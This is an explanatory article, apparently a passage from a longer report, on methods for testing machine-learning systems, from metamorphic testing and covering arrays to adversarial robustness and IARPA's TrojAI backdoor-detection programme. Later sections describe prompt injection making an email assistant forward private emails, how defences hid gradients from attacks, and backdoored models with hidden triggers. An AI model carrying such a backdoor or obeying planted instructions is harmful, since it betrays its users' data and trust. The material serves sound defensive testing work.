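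DeepTest is now mainly of historical interest. The models it tested controlled only steering, and it checked their outputs on recorded images without using those outputs to move a car. It also depended on how well Photoshop effects imitated the weather. DeepRoad soon replaced these effects with scenes from a generative model. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the new images were better, but testers had to train the generator first.

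### Metamorphic tests for language models

If a tester rewords a passage without changing its meaning, a language model should usually answer a question about it in the same way. In other tests the answer should change, for instance when the tester swaps "before" and "after" in the question.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from earlier research. They programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a statement followed from a description of a man. It correctly answered that the description left the matter open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement followed. The test detected this contradiction without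 a reference answer.

Labelled data revealed more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found 11% of failures that the labels had missed. They also avoid the cost of labelling, because testers can apply the same relation to as much unlabelled text as they like.

False alarms are a much bigger problem here than with steering. Cho and colleagues checked 937 reported violations by hand and give a figure of about 60%, but do not make clear whether this is the share of real faults or of false alarms. Even if about 60% were real faults, about two in five reports were false. Language is ambiguous, and an automatic paraphrase can change the meaning, in which case the model is right to change its answer. Real failures are also hard to repair. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, points out that their cause may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

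### Comparing different systems

In differential testing, testers give the same input to several systems that do the same job. If two steering models disagree sharply about a picture, at least one of them is wrong, so a person can check that picture first. DeepXplore, a predecessor of DeepTest, searched for inputs on which several neural networks disagreed.

The method misses any mistake that all the systems share. Language models learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, two systems that each err on 10% of inputs would err together on only 1%, and often in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions, although the companies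 had announced no connection between the models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the problem may well grow as models improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a majority vote can repeat their shared mistake. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Using the vote as the answer key would have marked the best model's correct answer wrong on at least 6.2% of the questions.

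Comparing systems works better when they fail for different reasons. Participants in the 2019 workshop, whose report Vanderbilt University submitted, suggested a car that combines models based on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) with an existing map. Fog can obscure the camera's view without affecting the map.

### Fixed limits

Testers can often say what a system must never do, even if they can't say exactly what it should do. For example, a bank's assistant must not reveal another customer's account number, and a steering model might have to keep the steering angle within the range that is safe at the car's current speed.

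Such rules catch dangerous outputs whatever their cause, and they need neither a label nor a second run. The same rules can guard the system in use, as in the "doer-checker" designs mentioned in the workshop report, where one component proposes an action and a separate one has to approve it. These designs are attractive because the checker can be an ordinary program with a specification that engineers can verify.

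However, a limit can't detect a bad output that stays within it. Steering ten degrees to the left may be safe on a bend but take the car into oncoming traffic on a straight road. An assistant that refuses every request is useless, but it passes a test that only checks whether it reveals an account number. Tightening the limits helps only up to a point, because a rule that depended on the position of every lane, car and pedestrian would amount to the full specification that nobody can write.

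### Grading by people and by models

Testers usually need someone to read an open-ended answer. A rubric makes the reader's job more definite by dividing a good answer into separate criteria. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of language models on questions about pancreatic cancer, an answer earns points for criteria it meets and loses points for listed faults. The score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

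A rubric for a contract summary might give 5 points for the end date, 3 for the penalty clause and 2 for the notice period, and take off 4 for an invented obligation. A summary with the right end date and penalty clause, no notice period and one invented obligation would score (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%. This score is easier to check than a general impression, but the rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so a summary that met every criterion but named the wrong customer would get full marks.

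Expert readers are expensive and disagree with one another, so many testers have a second language model apply the rubric. That model also needs testing, and several medical studies from 2026 compare such graders with human ones.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini as its grader and had eight trained annotators judge the same 3,864 rubric items. The grader and the annotators agreed on 95.37% of them. All the answers came from GLM-5, so agreement might be lower for a model that answers differently.

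*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, explains that high overall agreement between a grader and physicians can mislead because most answers meet most criteria. If physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, a grader that always says "met" will agree with them 90% of the time and catch no faults. *MAM-AI* therefore compared five candidate graders with physicians on 6,853 items and treated agreement on the "not met" items as decisive.

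*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, used a measure that accounts for this. It computed an F1 score for each verdict, "met" and "not met", and averaged the two. An F1 score is high only if the grader finds most of the cases where physicians gave that verdict and seldom gives it elsewhere. The grader that always says "met" would get about 0.47 in the example above, and a perfect grader would get 1. On 82,500 decisions, the study's own grading model scored 0.844 against a group of 90 physicians, most of them residents, and 0.808 against a more senior group of 45. A general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.782 and 0.771. The physicians didn't fully agree with one another, so no grader could have scored 1 against both groups.

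Agreement also varies with what the grader has to judge. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five model graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the graders into a jury helped little, as expected if they make the same mistakes. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, because a grader that judges factual completeness well may judge safety poorly.

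Even a grader that gets the average right can let serious faults through. Suppose 80 of 100 criteria are met, and the grader correctly marks 95% of those as met but also wrongly accepts 30% of the other 20. It will report 76 + 6 = 82 criteria as met, which is close to the true 80, but it will have missed 6 of the 20 faults. This may be good enough for ranking two models, but not for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to give to a patient.

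### Asking the same question many times

Testers often put each question to a language model many times because its answers vary. Agreement among the answers does not guarantee that they are right, so it is not a reliable substitute for a grader.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether the answers a model gives consistently are correct. It used 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, in batches of 50 answers to the same question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of batches. That answer was wrong in 48% of those batches. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

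These models date from 2025, the participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again the more consistent of the two, and both were right 48% of the time. The exact error rates will differ for newer models, but caution is still needed because a model can repeat the same wrong answer when it has learned a misconception or tends to pick a certain position in the list of options. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, though never strongly, so it can help testers decide which answers to check first.

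### Borrowing results from similar systems

All these methods need an output to judge, but some tests are too dangerous or expensive to run. Nobody can let a self-driving car loose among pedestrians to see what happens when its camera fails. Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a NIST white paper, propose testing a less critical system instead and applying the results to the critical one. The process has five phases:

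1. Assess how much harm the critical system could do.
2. Find or build proxies that resemble it in environment, purpose, operation, algorithms and development methods.
3. Run ordinary tasks on the proxies and the critical system to check that they behave alike.
4. List the ways each proxy could fail or be misused, and rank them by risk.
5. Test those cases on the proxies.

One proposal for testing a self-driving car is to work up from a robot vacuum cleaner to a robot that sprays weeds, then to a robot lawnmower. All of them have to navigate and avoid obstacles, and each is more like the car than the one before. Testers could, for example, disable the weed-spraying robot's camera and see whether it sprayed a vegetable or a person.

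Laplante and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal depends on similarity. They suggest adapting measures from transfer learning, in which a model is reused in a new setting, but they don't supply a measure or a threshold for sufficient similarity. The matching can also be rough. In their own example, the robot vacuum and the car both score 9 on a scale from 0 to 9 for risk to people.

Similar algorithms aren't enough when components are learned. Two machines that run the same hand-written program with the same settings will respond to the same input in the same way, but two networks of identical design may respond quite differently if one was trained on chair legs and the other on pedestrians. Laplante and colleagues say that confidence in the results depends on equivalent training data, which may sometimes be impossible to achieve. Speed and sensors matter too. A vacuum cleaner that notices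 an obstacle half a second late bumps into a chair, while a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres in that time.

The third phase can't fully establish whether the proxy's results apply to the car, because it compares the two systems only on tasks that testers can safely run on the car, and they need the proxy for the tasks they can't. A vacuum cleaner and a car might both steer around a box in good light but behave differently when a camera fails. A failure in the proxy is therefore more useful than a pass, because it gives engineers a specific fault to look for in the car, whereas a pass is weak evidence that the car would have coped.

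## How are test inputs chosen to expose failures?

Even with a way to judge outputs, testers can find failures only if some of the inputs make the system fail. Most test inputs are held-out data, a random part of the collected examples that developers set aside before training the model on the rest. Testing on this data finds common failures quickly. If a road-sign classifier errs on one photograph in twenty, a random test of 1,000 photographs will contain about 50 of its mistakes. But if it always misreads signs with a sticker on them, and one photograph in 10,000 shows such a sign, the test has only about a 10% chance of including one. A single such mistake would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point, and perhaps nobody would look at it.

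Held-out data also have the same gaps as the training data, because they come from the same collection. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network only on upright handwritten digits. It correctly read 99% of held-out upright digits but only 17% of digits rotated by 90 degrees, where random guessing would have scored about 10%. The failure is unsurprising given the training data, but the held-out score did not reveal it.

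Random data are still the best way to estimate how often a system fails in use, although showing that failures are very rare takes a great many tests. To find rare failures, testers have to choose inputs deliberately.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose testers list ten conditions that might make the road-sign classifier fail, each either present or absent. Ten conditions give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Combinatorial testing needs far fewer tests because it only has to cover every combination of a few conditions at a time.

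The simplest version covers pairs. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten conditions, and each pair has four settings (both absent, both present, or either one alone), so the tests have to include 180 settings. Six tests are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe how to build them. In the first test, every condition is absent. There are exactly ten ways to choose three of the other five tests, and each condition is present in a different three:

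| Test | Rain | Night | Dirty lens | Faded sign | Tilted sign | Half-hidden sign | Sticker | Second sign | High speed | Adverts nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
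| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To see why this works, pick any two columns:

- Both conditions are absent in test 1.
- Both are present in at least one test. Each has three ones in the last five rows, and two sets of three can't fit into five rows without overlapping.
- Each is present without the other in at least one test. The two columns have the same number of ones but in different rows, so each has a one where the other has a zero.

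For example, rain and adverts are both absent in test 1 and both present in test 4. Tests 2 and 3 have only rain, and tests 5 and 6 have only adverts. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Six is the smallest number of tests that works for ten conditions, and an eleventh condition would require a seventh test.

The array can miss failures that need three conditions together. Rain, night and adverts never occur in the same test, so a classifier that fails only when all three are present would pass. The same is true of 30 of the 120 possible sets of three conditions. Covering every setting of any three conditions takes 12 tests, and covering every setting of any four takes 24, still far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

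A software failure usually depends on only a few conditions. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, a single value, such as a file name that was too long, caused roughly 40% of the failures. Two values together caused another 30%, and combinations of three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports a similar pattern in other software, where all or nearly all failures involved at most six factors, and recommends tests that cover combinations of four to six factors.

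That evidence comes mostly from conventional software. Failures of learned components can also involve several conditions. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* mentions a fatal crash between a car in autonomous mode and a truck, involving four factors: the truck's white color, the bright sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle. But testing each combination once shows less than it does for ordinary software, because a classifier that correctly reads one tilted sign in the rain may still misread the next. Testers therefore need several photographs for each row of the array.

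A covering array also can't help with conditions that nobody listed. If nobody listed reflections, for example, the array has no column for them, and testers would discover only by luck that the classifier mistakes a sign's reflection in a shop window for a real sign.

The proportion of failed tests also does not estimate the failure rate on the road, because each condition is present in half of the six tests, while hardly any real signs have stickers on them. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) could not reproduce the developer's own quality figures with test sets chosen in this way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore proposes sampling combinations according to how likely they are in use. This would give a better estimate, but rare combinations would again be rare in the test.

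### Gaps in the training data

NIST and Virginia Tech have adapted combinatorial testing to learned components by comparing the test data with the training data. The measure they use, which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced, is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another:

share missing = (combinations in the test data but not in the training data) / (combinations in the test data)

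Suppose the test photographs contain 160 of the 180 settings of two conditions, and 40 of those 160 never occur in the training photographs. The share of tested settings missing from training is then 40/160, or 25%. Testers can calculate this share without looking inside the model, which is useful to a government agency that has bought a model but has no right to inspect it.

Cody and colleagues tried this on the rotated digits. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and which of 25 regions it fell into on a map of the images made by another network. They then separated the images whose pairs of values had all occurred in training from those with at least one new pair:

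| Rotation | Accuracy, no new pairs | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |

The new pairs clearly picked out harder images, but this depended heavily on the choice of factors. Density and loops hardly change when a digit is rotated, and in early experiments without the map, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. They added the map because it does change with rotation. Someone testing a model for an unsuspected weakness would not know which factor to add.

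How often a combination occurs in the training data may also matter. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can learn almost nothing from a single occurrence. In their pilot study on one dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes improved performance and sometimes harmed it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. This makes it hard to set a rule for how many examples of each combination are enough.

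### Graded corruptions

Fog and blur vary in degree, so marking them only as present or absent describes them poorly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Software applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital noise, at five severities each. This produces 75 corrupted versions of every photograph, all with the original label, so testers can see at what severity a classifier starts to fail.

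Hendrycks and Dietterich compared image classifiers from AlexNet to ResNet and found a negligible change in relative robustness. The newer classifiers were more accurate on clean photographs, but corrupting the photographs still raised their error rates by about as much. For example, if an old classifier errs on 40% of clean photographs and 70% of corrupted ones, and a new one errs on 25% and 55%, the new one is better on both, but corruption raises both error rates by 30 percentage points.

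Those classifiers are now old, and the test itself has critics. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes later researchers who argued that ImageNet-C often underestimates robustness because it gives models no chance to adapt to a corruption over successive pictures. A car that drives into fog usually stays in it for a while, so its software could adapt after the first few pictures. The objection is a good one for cars but weaker for a system that receives unrelated pictures from many users.

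A recent successor, *M$^3$-Test* (2026), tests models that answer questions about pictures by altering the picture and the question together. It uses covering arrays to limit the number of tests, and notes that this number depends on how testers define the factors. For example, a picture might have 75 versions, which differ in corruption type and severity, and a question 20 versions, made by four kinds of rewording at five strengths. If testers treat the picture version and the question version as two factors, covering every pair takes 75 × 20 = 1,500 tests. If they treat corruption type, severity, kind of rewording and strength as four separate factors, 75 tests can cover every pair of values. But those 75 tests may never combine the heaviest fog with the worst spelling, because that combination sets all four factors and the tests are only guaranteed to cover pairs.

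### Checklists of behaviour

For text, testers often start from the skills that a model needs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method with a grid that has language skills along one side and types of test along the other. The testers go through the grid and write tests for each cell. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types, which might look like this for a program that rates hotel reviews as positive or negative:

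| Type | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The breakfast was not good." | Negative |
| Invariance | Replace "Leeds" with "York" in a review | No change |
| Directional expectation | Add "The room was filthy." to a review | More negative |

The second and third types are metamorphic relations. CheckList includes a software tool that turns a few ideas into many tests. For example, a sentence with ten possible nouns and ten adjectives gives a hundred tests of negation, though they are so similar that a model will probably pass or fail most of them together.

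In one trial, a team responsible for a commercial program of this kind found new bugs in it, although they had already tested it extensively. In another, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that accuracy on held-out data often overestimates how well language models work.

Large language models have since replaced most of the programs that CheckList first tested. The approach also applies to these models, and the metamorphic relations that Cho and colleagues collected are a much longer list of the same sort. But people still have to think of the skills to test, so a checklist, like a covering array, misses whatever nobody thought to include.

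### Search in simulation

The methods so far fix the tests in advance, but in a simulator each test can depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a tester might simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van in front of a car, and specify which quantities may vary, such as his walking speed and the moment he steps out. A program runs the scene, records the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the car, changes the quantities slightly and runs it again. It keeps the changes that reduce this distance, and stops when the two collide or its computing time runs out. The oracle is the rule that the car must not hit anyone.

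Search is suited to speeds and distances, which can take any value within a range, and covering arrays to conditions that have only a few possible values. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) combined the two methods in this way.

A search that looks only for collisions will find some that no driver could avoid, such as when a pedestrian sprints under the wheels, and engineers learn nothing about the car from these. *SPHINX* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely failures. The method treats the scene as a series of decisions about what happens next and favors sequences that are both dangerous and fairly probable.

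The search is still limited to the scene the tester designed. If the scene has no cyclists, the program will never find a collision with one. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) reports that testers usually decide for themselves what can vary instead of taking it from crash records. *SPHINX* mentions some newer tools that use language models to turn written reports into simulated scenes, which should help with situations that have already caused trouble.

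A search can also keep finding variations of one failure. NIST's page on autonomous systems quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering every combination of three factors found all the types of fault, while search and random testing did not find them all in every experiment. NIST promotes combinatorial testing and chose the studies on that page, but the result is plausible because a covering array spreads tests across the whole list of conditions, whereas a search concentrates on the most promising area.

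### Activity inside the network

Another approach is to measure how much of the model the tests have used. Programmers do this with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If one photograph activates 40 of a network's 100 neurons and a second activates 20 others, coverage is 60%. DeepXplore's search for disagreements between networks also favoured inputs that activated neurons not yet covered.

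Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of inputs activates, depends on the network and the activation threshold. The 10,000 test images of the standard digit collection covered between 58% and 84% of neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and adds that unusual failures remained to be found after coverage reached 100%.

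Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) doubted that increasing neuron coverage was a meaningful objective when generating tests for deep neural networks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) appears to cite this result in its own case against relying on coverage. The doubt is reasonable because a neuron, unlike a line of code, is rarely faulty by itself. A test can reveal a faulty line of code only by running it, so unused lines are a real gap in testing. But the same neurons may be active when a classifier reads a stop sign correctly and when it misreads one.

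In response, researchers have designed finer measures. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Another, NLC, published in 2023, uses the spread of the outputs and the correlations between neurons. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers had suggested ignoring inputs that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to judge when they have tested enough.

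Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of mistakes it revealed. Cody and colleagues replied by citing their own results with rotated digits. But those results concern combinations in the data, not neurons, so they support a different kind of coverage and don't answer the criticism of neuron coverage. According to NIST's page on autonomous systems, it is "far from clear" that neuron coverage has much to do with correctness or safety. *M$^3$-Test* judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes, which seems the better standard.

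### Tests written by language models

Language models can now write tests in large numbers. The best measurements concern tests of ordinary code, where a computer can check part of the work. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), four language models each used four strategies to write tests for 895 functions, which gave 14,320 results:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | 10,329 | 72.1% |
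| Did not compile | 1,437 | 10.0% |
| Failed when run | 1,384 | 9.7% |
| Placeholder instead of a test | 1,073 | 7.5% |
| Unclassified | 97 | 0.7% |

About 28% of the tests were unusable, including 623 (4% of the total) that had a wrong expected output. Other experiments had worse results. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), roughly 80% of the tests compiled, but about half failed, probably in most cases because the model predicted the wrong output.

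*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid tests. The most common fault, found in 28 of them, was checking for behaviour that was not in the specification. A model trained on a great deal of code presumably fills gaps in a specification with the behaviour of similar programs.

"Usable" here means only that the test compiled and ran properly. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that a model that writes tests by reading the code may copy a defect into the expected output. Suppose a shop should give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but its code gives it only above 100. The model may write a test that expects no discount at exactly 100 euros, and that test will pass despite the defect. A correct test would fail, so someone who discarded all failing tests would lose the one that revealed the defect. *How effective are traditional test criteria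 at detecting bugs* (2026) found that describing the intended behaviour to the model helped, but not enough to make the tests reliable, so people still had to check the expected outputs.

Checking tests is harder for learned components. A computer can't automatically discard the worst written questions for a contract summariser, as it can with code that fails to compile, and a wrong expected answer looks much like a right one. It is therefore safer to have language models write the inputs, such as unusual contracts or awkwardly worded requests, and to judge the outputs with rules that people have checked.

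## How is security tested when attackers adapt to the defence?

Testing against a list of known attacks can show that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure. If a road-sign classifier misreads one of 1,000 doctored photographs, an attacker can exploit that weakness. Even if it reads all 1,000 correctly, the attacker can still make another one. The classifier's score on a fixed list is therefore an upper bound on how well it will do against someone who picks the worst possible input, and it may do much worse.

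An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts using knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Testers have to use such attacks to find out how well a defence will hold up, so the result depends on their skill as well as on the defence.

### Accuracy under the worst change

Suppose a tester has n photographs. Call the i-th photograph xᵢ, its right label yᵢ, and the classifier's label for any photograph f(x). The expression 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then ordinary accuracy on clean, unaltered photographs is

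clean accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Robust accuracy counts a photograph only if the classifier labels it correctly after every change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min<sub>δ allowed</sub> 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The minimum is 0 if any allowed change causes an error. Leaving the photograph unchanged is always allowed, so robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy.

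The tester has to say which changes are allowed. In research on images, a common rule is that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 256, which people can hardly see. Even this strict rule allows a huge number of changes. A tiny picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values under the rule, so the number of permitted versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all. Testers instead use the attacks they have, as in this invented example with five photographs:

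| Photograph | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C, invented later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Clean accuracy is 80%. Attacks A and B each reduce it to 60% when used alone. But an attacker who has both will use whichever one works on each photograph, so the classifier gets only photographs 1 and 4 right, an accuracy of 40%. When someone invents attack C, accuracy falls to 20%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A fourth attack may make the classifier get photograph 1 wrong too, so 20% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

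The formula covers only the changes the tester allowed. Tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so a classifier could be robust to every change the 8-step rule allows and still misread the sign. Participants in the Georgetown and Stanford workshop were referring to this sort of mismatch when they complained about unrealistic attacks.

### Nine defences from 2018

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). It re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine papers argued that their method would stop an attacker with full access to the network and the defence. To keep the tests fair, the re-examination used each paper's own assumptions about what the attacker knew and how much they could change an image.

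Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The standard test at the time was a program that searched for harmful changes step by step. It chose each step using the gradient, which measures how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. A defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier any better. The harmful changes still exist, but the program no longer finds them, so the developer concludes that the classifier is robust.

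Athalye and colleagues then wrote attacks to suit each defence. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the seventh, which they counted as a partial success. (Several of the papers had combined their idea with a second defence. These figures are for the new idea alone.)

The two defences that did not rely on this effect both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier to label altered pictures correctly. One kept an accuracy of 47% under attack. The other kept 15%, although its attacker could make changes only half as large. By comparison, an undefended classifier correctly labelled 95% of the unaltered pictures in the same collection. Athalye and colleagues added that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

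They left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs. A proof that no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which failed attacks cannot provide, however many are tried. The bound holds only for the changes covered by the proof.

For testers, the most useful part of the paper is probably its list of warning signs:

- A search that takes a single step finds more failures than one that takes many.
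- An attacker who can't see inside the network does better than one who can.
- Some attacks fail even when there is no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds failures that the search missed.
- A higher limit on the change doesn't lead to clearly more failures.

Each of these suggests that the search is broken. For example, an attacker with no limit on how much he can change an image could replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign, so the test is at fault if he doesn't always succeed.

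Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to accept a defence as robust if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that some defences that add random noise to the network obfuscate gradients without showing the listed signs. The checklist, like the tests it was meant to correct, could therefore make a weak defence look robust. A developer who knows the five signs can, even without bad intent, end up with a defence that avoids them.

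Researchers have also tried to make weak testing less common by standardising the attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning by the tester, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank image classifiers. A photograph counts as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack in the set, as in the 40% figure above. This makes results comparable and stops developers from choosing a weak attack to test their own defence. But the set is fixed and developers can see it, so a leaderboard score is also an upper bound on accuracy against attackers who adapt.

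### Other attacks that need tests

Altered pictures are only one kind of attack. NIST's current list is in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which divides AI into predictive systems, such as the road-sign classifier, and generative ones, such as the contract summariser. Its main families of attack call for quite different tests:

| Family | What the attacker does | What a tester could measure |
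|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Accuracy under the allowed changes |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | Whether the finished model has hidden behaviour |
| Privacy attacks | Learns about the training data, or copies the model | How much a tester can recover |
| Prompt injection | Gives a language model instructions that override its proper ones | Whether the model follows them |
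| Misuse | Gets a generative model to help with something forbidden | How often the model complies |

There are several kinds of privacy attack. In one, membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which matters a great deal if the data came from a cancer clinic. A model that is very hard to fool can still reveal this information.

Vassilev and colleagues classify prompt injection under four attacker goals: stopping the system from working, corrupting its results, extracting private information, and misuse, which they list only for generative systems. One planted message might make an email assistant write a false summary, and another might make it forward private emails. A tester who checks only whether the summaries are accurate would miss the forwarded emails.

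Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, access and goal, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. Test results need the same details, because a 95% failure rate is stronger evidence of security if the attackers had the model's weights and a month to work than if they had only a chat window and an afternoon.

### TrojAI

A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, so ordinary test inputs seldom expose the backdoor. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began its TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme instead tested detectors, which are programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. Each test item was a whole trained model, either clean or backdoored.

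This design restores an advantage of cryptographic testing, because the testers made the models themselves and so knew the right answer for each. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports a total of 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from models with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

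The programme ran in rounds, each built around one kind of task. The first used models that classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto pictures of roads. Research teams received 1,000 of these models, each labelled as clean or backdoored, to develop their detectors. NIST kept another 100 for the test and 100 more to check whether the teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the test. NIST ran the teams' detectors on its own computers. In later rounds the teams got far fewer examples, sometimes a single clean model and a single backdoored one, because a real buyer would have few or none.

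Two detection methods did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers inside the model. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach of the programme.

#### Scoring the detectors

At first the main score was cross-entropy. If a detector outputs a probability p that a model has a backdoor, its penalty is −ln(p) when there is one and −ln(1 − p) when there isn't. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69.

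This score penalises confident mistakes severely. Suppose a detector judges ten models. For nine of them it gives the right answer a probability of 99%, for a penalty of 0.01 each. For the tenth it gives the right answer only 0.01%, for a penalty of 9.21. Its average penalty is 0.93, which is worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time. The teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers instead of improving their detectors.

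The programme later switched to ROC-AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. These are the highest values that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

| Round | Models in the test | Highest ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
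| Traffic signs, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

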